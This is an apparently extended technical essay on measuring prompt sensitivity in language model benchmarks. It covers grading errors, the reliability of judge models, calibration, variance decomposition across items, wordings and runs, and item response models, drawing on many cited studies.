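Many evaluators use a rule first and send an answer to a grading model only when the rule finds nothing. This saves computation but leaves the rule's matching errors uncorrected. On multiple-choice tasks, this approach raised agreement with the reference marks only from 88.8% to 90.5%, while using the grading model for every answer raised it to 97.7%.

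### How much sensitivity remains with a better grader

The best-known test of whether grading explains prompt sensitivity is *Flaw or Artifact?*, by Hua, Tang and colleagues. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, at temperature zero ("greedy decoding"). They left three of the open models out of NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, because its texts were too long for those models. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and reply format. One called for the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]", which makes "I" a likelier first word than any answer letter.

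On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the team scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the options. They also had every model write out its answers, and gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the written response to judge. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper gives the judged range as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a deviation; 0.017 would fit.)

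Rankings also became more stable. The team measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. These are averages over all pairs of templates, for the four open models:

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

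The GPQA figure is a significant exception to the paper's conclusion. Even with the judge, the ranking of the four models on these graduate-level science questions changed considerably across templates.

Scoring answers doesn't always require a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the team used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether two are equivalent. Rank agreement across all seven models was 0.96 with both the program and the language model judge. On NarrativeQA, a cruder rule scored answers by the words they shared with the key, so "Fifty years" got half marks when the key was "50 years".

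A lenient judge could make a model look steadier than it is, so the team also had three students mark 3,600 answers by hand. These were one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but less closely on NarrativeQA (0.67). On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. This share was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 52% on GPQA.

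The model's correctness changed with the template on about a quarter of the questions. Some of these changes may be run-to-run noise, and on MATH the templates also came with different worked examples. But the changes matter a great deal for some target quantities. Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed across templates, but its correctness changed on 14% of the hand-marked questions. Its accuracy on the hand-marked set would therefore be 14 points higher with the best template for each question than with the worst. The study is good evidence that mean accuracy is steadier than older work suggested, but weak evidence about worst cases.

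It also varied only the templates, not the questions, and didn't search for wordings that make models fail. Its models date from 2024 and early 2025, but two older ones showed the same pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation, for example, fell from 0.14 to 0.02, so the artifact isn't specific to one generation of models.

Some large effects lack this kind of check. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy by 23 to 47 points when the five models they tested sorted news stories by topic. They didn't report re-scoring those answers with a second rule, so we can't tell how many were wrong and how many just took an unexpected form.

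### The judge's own sensitivity to wording

A judging model's verdicts can depend on the wording of its own prompt. In a small test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two prompts with the same meaning to ask judges which of two responses was better. GPT-4o-mini's majority preference was the same under both prompts for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 7 of 10. Comparing an answer with a key is much easier than choosing the better of two responses, but the choice of judge can still affect the scores. When Hua's team replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, most results hardly changed, but the standard deviation of Gemini's own accuracy fell from 0.020 to 0.005.

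Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separated the effect of a judge's prompt from the quality of what it rates. They used a graded response model, a statistical model for ordered scores such as 1 to 5. The probability that a judge with prompt p gives answer j a score of at least k is

1 / (1 + exp(−aₚ(qⱼ − tₚₖ))).

Each answer has a quality qⱼ that is the same for every prompt. Each prompt has its own thresholds tₚₖ for how good an answer must be to earn each score, and its own aₚ for how sharply the scores separate good answers from bad ones. For example, suppose an answer of quality 0.5 is scored with two prompts that both have a = 2. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0 with the first prompt and 1 with the second, the answer has a 73% chance of getting at least 4 with the first and a 27% chance with the second.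 In the model, that difference comes from the prompts, because the answer is the same.

The researchers tested seven judges on criteria such as the fluency of a summary. Each judge used an original prompt and three lightly edited versions, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much estimated quality varied among answers with the same score. They called a judge consistent if this figure's coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) across the four prompts was below 0.10. They also required at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences rather than estimation error.

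No judge met both conditions on every criterion. On summaries, GPT-4o's coefficient was 0.05 or 0.06 for relevance, consistency and fluency but 0.29 for coherence. GPT-4o-mini did well on relevance (0.04) and coherence (0.06) but very badly on consistency (0.92). The paper concludes that larger judges are more robust on text, but its results include clear exceptions. For the coherence of chatbot responses, Qwen3-235B had a coefficient of 0.78, while the much smaller Qwen3-30B had 0.21. All seven judges failed the consistency condition on every image criterion.

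More detailed instructions usually helped. When GPT-4o judged how natural a dialogue was, they lowered its coefficient from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for written reasoning lowered it to 0.01. But adding the request for reasoning made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five dialogue criteria, so each judge needs to be tested separately.

These were quality ratings, and judges may well be steadier when they mark answers right or wrong. The same approach works for right-or-wrong marking, with one threshold per judge prompt for its strictness. A strict judge prompt lowers scores overall, but it creates false sensitivity only if it penalizes some forms of answer more than others. An evaluator can reduce that risk by using the same judge, version and prompt throughout, and by showing the judge the original item rather than its rewording. If the options were reordered or renumbered, the judge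 also needs the labels the model received.

### Correcting biased answer probabilities

Evaluators who compare probabilities can try to remove a model's bias toward certain labels. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) lists several sources of this bias, including how common a label is in the prompt's worked examples and whether it appears near the end of the prompt. Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, estimates the bias by replacing the question with a meaningless placeholder such as "N/A". If the model still assigns "yes" a probability of 70%, the evaluator scales down the model's probability for "yes" on the real questions.

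Batch calibration takes the logarithm of each label's probability and subtracts that label's average over the whole batch of real questions. For yes-or-no questions, this amounts to subtracting the average log-odds of "yes". Suppose the log-odds are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for four questions, so the model answers yes, yes, yes, no. The average is 1.0, and after subtraction the answers are yes, yes, no, no. If the correct answers are yes, yes, no, no, accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. If they are yes, yes, yes, no, it falls from 100% to 75%. The correction removes a tendency to answer "yes" whether it comes from bias in the model or from a test on which "yes" is usually right. It also makes each answer depend on the other questions in the batch, as *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) points out.

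In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found both effects when they compared robustness methods. They tested eight open models on 52 tasks with ten formats each, and included two worked examples in every prompt. Batch calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly narrowed the spread between the best and worst formats for six. But its performance fell more than any other method's when they made one label correct for 90% of the items.

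Averaging probabilities over several formats narrowed the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could pull down the average. Further training on varied formats raised accuracy a lot but narrowed the spread for only one model. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, tested on ten of the tasks, had average spreads of 3 and 5 points, compared with 16 and 19 for two small open models. Their spreads on single tasks still reached 8 to 10 points. Majority voting over formats reduced their average spreads to 2 and 3 points.

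The study seems to contradict Hua and colleagues on one question. For all eight models, ranking the options by probability gave steadier scores than requiring the written answer to match the key exactly. Gemma-2 9B, whose accuracy swung widely under probability scoring in Hua's study, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points with probabilities and 16 with exact matching. The two worked examples in the prompt probably explain the difference, since they show the model that it should reply with the bare answer. Hua's multiple-choice templates had no examples, and some asked for whole sentences. A strict scoring method seems to be stable when the prompt reliably produces the form of answer the method requires, whether it uses probabilities or text.

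All these corrections also change what the evaluator measures. A score after batch calibration or a majority vote measures the model plus the correction, but an ordinary user gets the model without it. These corrections suit an evaluator who wants to know what information the model holds, or a company that will build the same correction into its product.

### A grading procedure

The following steps find most grading errors before they turn into apparent wording effects.

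1. Store the full text of every answer, and note which ones hit the length limit.
2. Draw the same number of answers, say 100, for every combination of model and wording. Grade each with a fixed rule and with a judging model, which tend to make different mistakes.
3. Have a person settle every disagreement and check a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which grader gave which mark.
4. Estimate m and f (the shares of correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted) separately for each wording.
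5. If they differ between wordings, improve the grader and re-grade everything.

The third step matters because two graders can make the same mistake. *LogicSkills* (2026) had GPT-4o check 100 answers extracted by another model. A person then reviewed the five answers GPT-4o flagged and ten of the 95 it passed, and the paper estimated extraction accuracy at 98–99%. But ten answers are too few to rule out a 20% error rate among those 95.

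You can correct the score without re-grading by computing p = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − m − f). In the opening example, 56% / 0.70 recovers the true 80%. But estimating m from 80 correct answers adds a standard error of about 6 percentage points to the result, so a better grader is usually worth the effort.

Adversarial searches need the most care because they select for grading errors as well as defective wordings. The evaluator should therefore re-grade every failure the search finds.

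The published results should separate wrong answers from answers in the wrong form. For the two wordings in the opening example, they might look like this:

| Outcome | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the requested form | 78% | 56% |
| Correct, in another form | 2% | 24% |
| Wrong | 19% | 17% |
| No final answer, or cut off | 1% | 3% |

A company whose software can read only the requested format should use the first row, and for that purpose the second wording really is 22 points worse. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do the arithmetic should add the first two rows, which total 80% for both wordings.

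## Splitting the variation in scores by source

Once the grader treats every wording alike, the evaluator has a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each item, a column for each wording and perhaps several runs in each cell. These results vary because some items are harder, the wording matters, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Dividing the total variance among these sources measures how much wording matters. It also lets the evaluator work out whether adding items, wordings or runs would make the score most precise.

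### Between items and within them

Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly with wording j, and 0 if it doesn't. Let p̄ᵢ be the share of wordings with which it gets item i right, and p̄ the average over all items. The distance of each mark from the overall average has two parts:

Yᵢⱼ − p̄ = (p̄ᵢ − p̄) + (Yᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the whole table gives the variance. The cross term disappears because the deviations Yᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ add up to zero within each item. For marks of 0 and 1, the variance within item i is p̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ), so

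Var(Y) = average of (p̄ᵢ − p̄)² + average of p̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ).

By the law of total variance, the variance in scores is the sum of the variance between items and the average variance within them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same law to separate the noise due to sampling questions from the noise due to generating different answers to one question.

Suppose a model receives four items in four wordings each, once per wording:

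| Item | Share of wordings answered correctly | (p̄ᵢ − p̄)² | p̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.316 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5625 | 0.137 | 0.109 |

The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246, and 0.109 of it, or 44%, lies within items.

This calculation treats the four items and four wordings as the only ones of interest. If they are a sample from a larger population, the item averages are noisy, and some of the spread between them comes from variation within items. The usual correction divides by 3 instead of 4 in each variance, then subtracts a quarter of the within-item variance from the variance of the item averages. The between-item and within-item variances are then both 0.146, so the within-item share rises from 44% to 50%.

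### Why the evaluator needs repeated runs

Suppose the model got item 3 right with the first two wordings and wrong with the other two. It may always succeed with the first two and always fail with the others, which would be a large wording effect. Or it may have a 50% chance with every wording, which would be no wording effect. The within-item variance is 0.25 in both cases, so a single run per wording can't distinguish them.

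Running each wording several times can. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability of a correct answer to item i with wording j, and let p̄ᵢ now be the average of these probabilities for item i. The variance then has three parts:

Var(Y) = Varᵢ(p̄ᵢ) + averageᵢ[Varⱼ(pᵢⱼ)] + averageᵢⱼ[pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

The variation in scores comes from items, wordings and repeated runs. Suppose more runs show that the model always gets item 2 right with three wordings and always gets it wrong with the fourth, but has a 50% chance of getting item 3 right with every wording. The item part is still 0.137 (56% of the total), and the other 44% splits into 0.047 (19%) from wording and 0.063 (25%) from runs. An evaluator who had attributed the whole 44% to wording would have overstated the wording part by a factor of more than two.

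A few runs per wording give only a rough estimate of pᵢⱼ, and the error in these estimates inflates the variance attributed to wording. With ten runs per wording, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.025 between the observed success rates of different wordings on item 3. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes the same problem with estimates of ability, which are more spread out than the true abilities because each contains some error. To correct for the variance expected from chance, the evaluator subtracts the average of p̂ᵢⱼ(1 − p̂ᵢⱼ)/(R − 1) from the observed variance between wordings, where p̂ᵢⱼ is the observed success rate and R is the number of runs per wording. With hundreds of items, even two runs per wording give a usable estimate.

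Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, applied a three-part split of this kind to open-ended estimates, such as how many trucks it takes to move a given number of boxes. They asked each question with three different values of a key number, in 50 paraphrases, and collected 50 responses to every version at temperature 1, for a total of 7,500 responses per task. They paraphrased each question by having GPT-4o-mini translate it through two other languages and back into English.

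Differences between runs accounted for the largest share of the variation in scores, on average, for all five open models tested. Wording mattered much less, accounting for about 0.4% of the variance on the truck question for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These questions allow many reasonable answers, so runs vary more than they would on arithmetic. But an evaluator who collected one response per paraphrase would have mistaken almost all of that variation for sensitivity to wording.

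### Large drops in Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* applied the two-part split to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 (both since replaced by newer models) and six open Llama and Qwen models. It altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: word-level noise (such as typos, missing function words and extra spaces), padding (five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt), added context (such as personas and emotional phrases) and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type.

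| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. The study suggests that models may handle paraphrases well, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have been easier because they standardized the language. Typos did more damage, but the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, which is a higher rate than most real users produce.

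Putting quotation marks around the prompt caused the largest drop in the table. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 22%, slightly below random guessing on these tests, and from 33% to 11% when the prompt also included worked examples. The drop probably isn't a loss of ability, since the grader accepted a letter only inside a particular tag and may have rejected many answers for their format. Word-level noise similarly caused almost complete failure on a programming benchmark, because models copied the broken words from the prompt into their code, which then wouldn't run.

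A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks, and 0.88 to 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. With six models, one swap between neighbors gives a correlation of 0.94, so the milder changes typically had the effect of one or two such swaps. A fairer baseline would be how often the ranking changes when the original test is repeated, but this can't be measured because each prompt was run only once.

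The within-item share of the variance was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items accounted for most of the variance on the other four benchmarks. *Brittlebench* attributes the high shares to saturation, meaning that many models have reached a similar level on these tests. Guessing might also explain the high share on GPQA, whose questions are graduate-level, because if a model guessed afresh on every question in every wording, all of the variance would lie within items.

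In a separate test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by up to about 45 points when the team combined two changes, and the order mattered. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but hardly more robust. Its average drop under three kinds of word-level noise fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points, or about 15% (the paper reports 17%).

*Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once, so it calls the share of variation it attributes to wording an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that variation between runs is negligible when models answer almost deterministically. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, but outputs can vary even then, and it is unknown how much of that share is noise between runs.

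### Treating wordings as a sample

A variance share describes the wordings that the evaluator used. Generalizing to other wordings is a further step, and it easily goes wrong. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this error the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" and illustrated it with a thought experiment by Edmund Coleman. One experimenter wants to show that people handle nouns better than verbs, and another wants to show the opposite. Each draws a random list of nouns and verbs and tests many people on it. Both can get statistically significant results in opposite directions even if nouns and verbs are equally easy, because each list contains some unusually easy or hard words. Testing more people doesn't help, because everyone in an experiment sees the same list.

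Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) showed in *Can We Count on LLMs?* that a benchmark with one prompt has the same weakness. They gave GPT-4, now a very old model, random lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how often "mango" appeared. Putting the question after the list instead of before it raised accuracy from 89.0% to 96.6% on ten-word lists and from 48.2% to 76.2% on twenty-word lists, with 500 lists per condition.

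The usual formula gives the 48.2% figure a margin of error of about 4 points, far less than the 28-point gap between the prompts. The formula accounts only for the random choice of lists. Ball and colleagues point out that it therefore gives only a lower bound on the error of a claim about how well the model counts.

The solution is to treat wording as a random effect, meaning that the wordings in the test are a sample from a population and their effects have a variance to estimate. A fixed effect belongs to particular conditions that the evaluator chose on purpose. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, builds a framework called total evaluation error on this distinction. It adapts generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to find out how much exam marks depend on the questions and examiners.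 The score on item i with prompt wording v, temperature h and model m is

Y = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + τₕ + λₘ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + (ατ)ᵢₕ + (φτ)ᵥₕ + (αλ)ᵢₘ + (φλ)ᵥₘ + ε + ρ.

| Term | Source of variation | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall average | Constant |
| αᵢ | Item | Random |
| φᵥ | Prompt wording | Random |
| τₕ | Temperature | Fixed |
| λₘ | Model, either the one under test or the judge | Fixed |
| (αφ)ᵢᵥ and the other pairs | Interactions, such as a wording that is hard only for certain items | Random |
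| ε | More complicated interactions | Random |
| ρ | Repeated runs | Random |

The model separates two effects that the earlier split combined. The variance of φᵥ, written σ²ₛ here, comes from shifts that a wording causes across all items. The variance of (αφ)ᵢᵥ, written σ²ₓ, comes from a wording's effects on particular items. The wordings must share the same task, item content and answer format, or φᵥ would also include changes in what the test measures.

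After estimating the variances in a pilot study, the evaluator can project the error of any other design. For one model at one temperature, with no judge, Messing's formula reduces to

Var(average score) = σ²ᵢ/N + σ²ₛ/V + σ²ₓ/(NV) + σ²ᵣ/(NVR),

where N, V and R are the numbers of items, wordings and runs, σ²ᵢ is the variance between items and σ²ᵣ is the variance between runs. (The formula merges ε with σ²ₓ.) The number of items doesn't appear under σ²ₛ. If every item uses the same single wording, then V is 1, and the error from that wording remains at σ²ₛ even with a million items.

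### Results for AILuminate and MMLU

Messing applied the framework to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The test used 141 responses from four chatbots to 36 prompts, and three judging models decided whether each response was safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between them about particular responses added 16.7%, and interactions between judges and prompt wordings added 12.4%. Differences between responses within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%.

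By itself, the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in scores. The chatbots' responses were already fixed, so this figure doesn't show whether rewording the original requests would have changed them.

Using three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one prompt. Adding more prompts and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

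The MMLU study needed no judge because the questions have an answer key. It covered 200 items, four prompt wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and the three wording terms together accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

Messing had dropped a fifth wording because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Marking those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variation attributed to wording from 2.7% to 70%. The result depended mainly on how Messing handled one badly formed prompt.

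In simulations with these data, Messing also compared ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls. Running one wording three times on each item gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the projections. Using all the calls on new items worked well until the 200 items ran out, after which the error stopped falling. The plan based on the projections then switched to new wordings, and its error was about half as large when the number of calls was higher.

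### Why the two studies disagree about MMLU

*Brittlebench* attributes over half of the variance on MMLU to wording, while Messing attributes only 2.7% to it. Both figures can be right, partly because the first is a share of the variance of single answers and the second is a share of the variance of an average over many answers.

The table illustrates how much this matters, using invented variances for a model with an accuracy of about 76%. Its last two columns describe an average over 200 items, four wordings and eight runs.

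| Source | Variance of a single answer | Share | Variance of the average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items (σ²ᵢ) | 0.0900 | 50% | 0.000450 | 71% |
| Shifts shared by all items (σ²ₛ) | 0.0004 | 0.2% | 0.000100 | 16% |
| Wording effects on particular items (σ²ₓ) | 0.0600 | 33% | 0.000075 | 12% |
| Runs (σ²ᵣ) | 0.0300 | 17% | 0.000005 | 1% |

With single runs, an evaluator would attribute the last three rows to wording and report a share of 50%. The two wording rows make up 28% of the variance of the average. Averaging over items greatly reduces the effects that wordings have on particular items, because these tend to cancel out. It doesn't reduce the shifts common to all items, so their share of the variance grows from almost nothing to 16%.

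The remaining differences are in the experiments. *Brittlebench* garbled and padded the questions, while Messing changed the instructions but not the questions. Most of the *Brittlebench* models were fairly small, and some were much weaker than the three in Messing's study. Messing's eight runs also kept run-to-run noise out of the wording share. Nobody has reported both kinds of share for the same models and rewordings, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

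A share can also rise when a model's sensitivity to wording hasn't changed. Suppose a test has 100 items, and on ten of them the model is right with half of the wordings and wrong with the rest. Of the other 90, it gets 45 right in every wording and 45 wrong in every wording. The total variance is 0.25 and the within-item part is 0.025, a share of 10%. A later model gets all 90 of those items right in every wording but is still right with only half of the wordings on the same ten. The within-item part is still 0.025, but the total has fallen to 0.0475, so the share is now 53%.

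Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a benchmark can look reliable overall but still be unable to separate the best models if every item is easy for them. A report that gives shares of the variance should therefore also give the variances themselves or the number of items that flip.

### Choosing the numbers of items, wordings and runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford 6,000 calls to the model in the last example and wants to estimate its accuracy over all similar items and wordings. Putting the variances into the projection formula gives these standard errors:

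| Items | Wordings of each | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 600 | 1 | 10 | 2.6 points |
| 300 | 20 | 1 | 1.8 points |
| 1,200 | 5 | 1 | 1.3 points |

With one wording, the standard error cannot fall below 2 points (the square root of 0.0004), however many items the evaluator adds. Extra runs help least, because they reduce only the last and smallest term. When the other terms are small, the best number of wordings is roughly √(calls × σ²ₛ/σ²ᵢ). Here that is √(6,000 × 0.0004/0.09), or about 5.

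These designs use the same templates for every item. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, recommend drawing a separate prompt setting for each item, including the task description, format, worked examples and option labels. Wording effects that would have shifted scores in the same direction on all items then raise scores on some and lower them on others. In the budget example, the average score on 6,000 items, with a separately drawn wording for each, would have a standard error of √(0.1804/6,000), or about 0.55 points. This works only if the wordings come from a large population. If the evaluator draws them from a pool of five templates, the error from the choice of those five remains.

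In Li and colleagues' experiments, drawing a template separately for each item lowered the correlation between items from 0.46 to 0.12 on Hellaswag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Reducing the standard deviation of the average score to 2 points took about 3 runs of the benchmark instead of 6.5. The 3-run method also varied more features of the prompt, so separate draws explain only part of the reduction in runs. However, separate draws make it hard to find out which templates are bad, because each template is used with few items.

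The evaluator needs a pilot study to estimate the variances. Messing recommends a small one that varies everything likely to vary in real use. The shared shift is the hardest part to estimate. With 50 items and two runs in the example, each wording's average would have a random error of almost 4 points, which would obscure shifts of around 2 points. With 500 items and one run, the error would be 1.3 points. A pilot should therefore use many items, even if that allows only one or two runs.

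Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a method for choosing the number of wordings without fitting a statistical model:

1. Choose an acceptable error and a risk of exceeding it. They suggest 1 accuracy point and 10%.
2. Define the population of meaning-preserving wordings.
3. Test a cheap reference model with a large number of wordings, such as 100, and treat the results as the truth. For each smaller number n, draw many subsets of n wordings and record how far their mean and variance are from the full results. Choose the smallest n for which 95% of these deviations are within the acceptable error. (The method takes the middle 90% of the deviations, which runs up to the 95th percentile.)
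4. Test every model with that many randomly drawn wordings, and report the distribution of scores.

The experiment covered five models that were leading at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The number of wordings needed differed between models and between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the standard deviation across wordings ranged from under 2 points for the steadiest model to about 7 for the least steady. If the standard deviation is s points, estimating the mean score to within 1 point 95% of the time takes about (1.96s)² wordings, which is 16 when s is 2 and 194 when s is 7.1.

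The second figure shows a weakness in treating 100 wordings as the truth. Any subset that contains most of the 100 will resemble the full set, so the method would recommend only about 67 wordings for a model this sensitive. If the recommended number is more than a small fraction of the wordings tested, the evaluator should test more. The reference model also needs to be at least as sensitive as the models being compared. Lior and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B needed more wordings than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so it could serve as a cautious choice of reference model.

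An evaluator who can't run the recommended number of wordings can use fewer and report a larger margin of error. The 1-point target leaves out the error from sampling questions. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 40% estimates accuracy on similar questions with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Using many wordings to reduce the wording error to 1 point makes sense only if the goal is to measure accuracy on those exact questions.

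### Calculating intervals

Answers to different wordings of one item tend to be right or wrong together, so they contain less information than the same number of answers to different items. The clustered bootstrap takes account of this by resampling whole items:

1. Draw N items at random from the N in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers to each drawn item together, and calculate the average score.
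3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For the design with 1,200 items and five wordings, treating all 6,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.55 points, while resampling whole items would give about 0.95. The second figure is right for a claim about these five wordings, since every resample contains all of them. For a claim about wordings in general, the evaluator has to add the variance from the shared shifts (0.0004/5), which raises the standard error to 1.3 points.

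With only five wordings, resampling them as well understates their variance by about a fifth. Fitting Messing's model avoids that bias, but the estimate is still rough. If the wordings' shared shifts have an estimated standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7. A cautious evaluator would use more wordings or widen the interval.

Ignoring the shared shifts does more harm as a test grows. Messing showed this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. Judging models rated the same responses under five prompt wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, a nominal 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the wrong value.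 A developer could exploit such errors by reporting only the most favorable setup.

When comparing two models, the evaluator should give both the same items and wordings and calculate an interval for the difference. Anything that affects both models equally then cancels out. How much of the wording effect cancels depends on how similarly wording affects the two models' scores. If the shared shifts from wording have a standard deviation of 2 points for each model, the difference between the models on one wording has a standard deviation of 2.8 points if the shifts are unrelated, 2 points if their correlation is 0.5, and 3.5 points if it is −0.5. Li and colleagues found mostly low correlations between models when they changed the worked examples in the prompt, and a moderately strong negative one between Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B. Using the same prompt for both models may therefore remove little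 of the error.

Some leaderboards leave out even the error from sampling items. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on 89 tasks in a computer's command line and bases its published intervals only on repeated runs of those tasks. Messing examined 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, and these intervals overlapped for all but four. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the system prompts, tools and control software around a model), the intervals overlapped for all 16.

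## Putting models and wordings on one scale

Variance components measure how much wording matters overall, but not how hard each wording is. An evaluator needs to know each wording's difficulty to compare a model tested on hard wordings with one tested on easy wordings. Many examination boards use item response theory to compare candidates who answered different sets of questions. This family of statistical models estimates the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

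### Adding wording to the item response model

These statistical models work with odds instead of percentages. A language model with an 80% chance of answering an item correctly has odds of 4 to 1. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty. A language model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is 1 higher, and a 95% chance when it is 3 higher.

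Wording adds a third term:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b − c

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and θ, b and c are ability, difficulty and severity, as before. This is a form of the many-facet Rasch model, which researchers often use to allow for strict and lenient human raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026), for example, uses the extra term for the severity of people who label hate speech. A severe rater is less likely to label a given comment hateful, much as a severe wording makes a model less likely to answer a given question correctly.

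A severity of 0.5 multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, for every model. The effect on percentages depends on the model's starting point:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | 1 | 3 |
| Success with a wording of severity 0 | 73% | 95% |
| Success with a wording of severity 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| Drop | 11 points | 3 points |
| Relative increase in errors | 40% | 60% |

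The stronger model looks almost four times as robust when measured by the drop in percentage points, but less robust than the weaker one when measured by the relative increase in errors. On the log-odds scale, the wording is equally severe for both. A company that wants to know how many extra customers will get a wrong answer should still use the drop in percentage points, but it is a poor measure of a model's sensitivity to wording.

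The evaluator has to fit the statistical model to answers on individual items, because severity estimated from overall accuracy is too low. Suppose half of the items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, and a language model has ability 0. It scores 88% on the easy items and 12% on the hard ones, or 50% overall. With a wording of severity 0.5, it scores 82% and 8%, or 45% overall. Calculating severity from the two overall scores would give 0.21, less than half the true value.

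Jo and Wilson also combine an item response model with a wording effect, but they add the effect to the probability instead of the log-odds. A wording that helps by 10 points would take a model from 95% to 105%. An early version of their proof that ability and wording can't be separated wrongly assumes that adding a constant to ability and subtracting it from the wording effect leaves the probability unchanged. The probability can change because ability passes through the logistic curve before the wording effect is added. Their conclusion still holds if every phrasing can have its own effect, because those effects can absorb any change in ability.

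### Fixing the zero point

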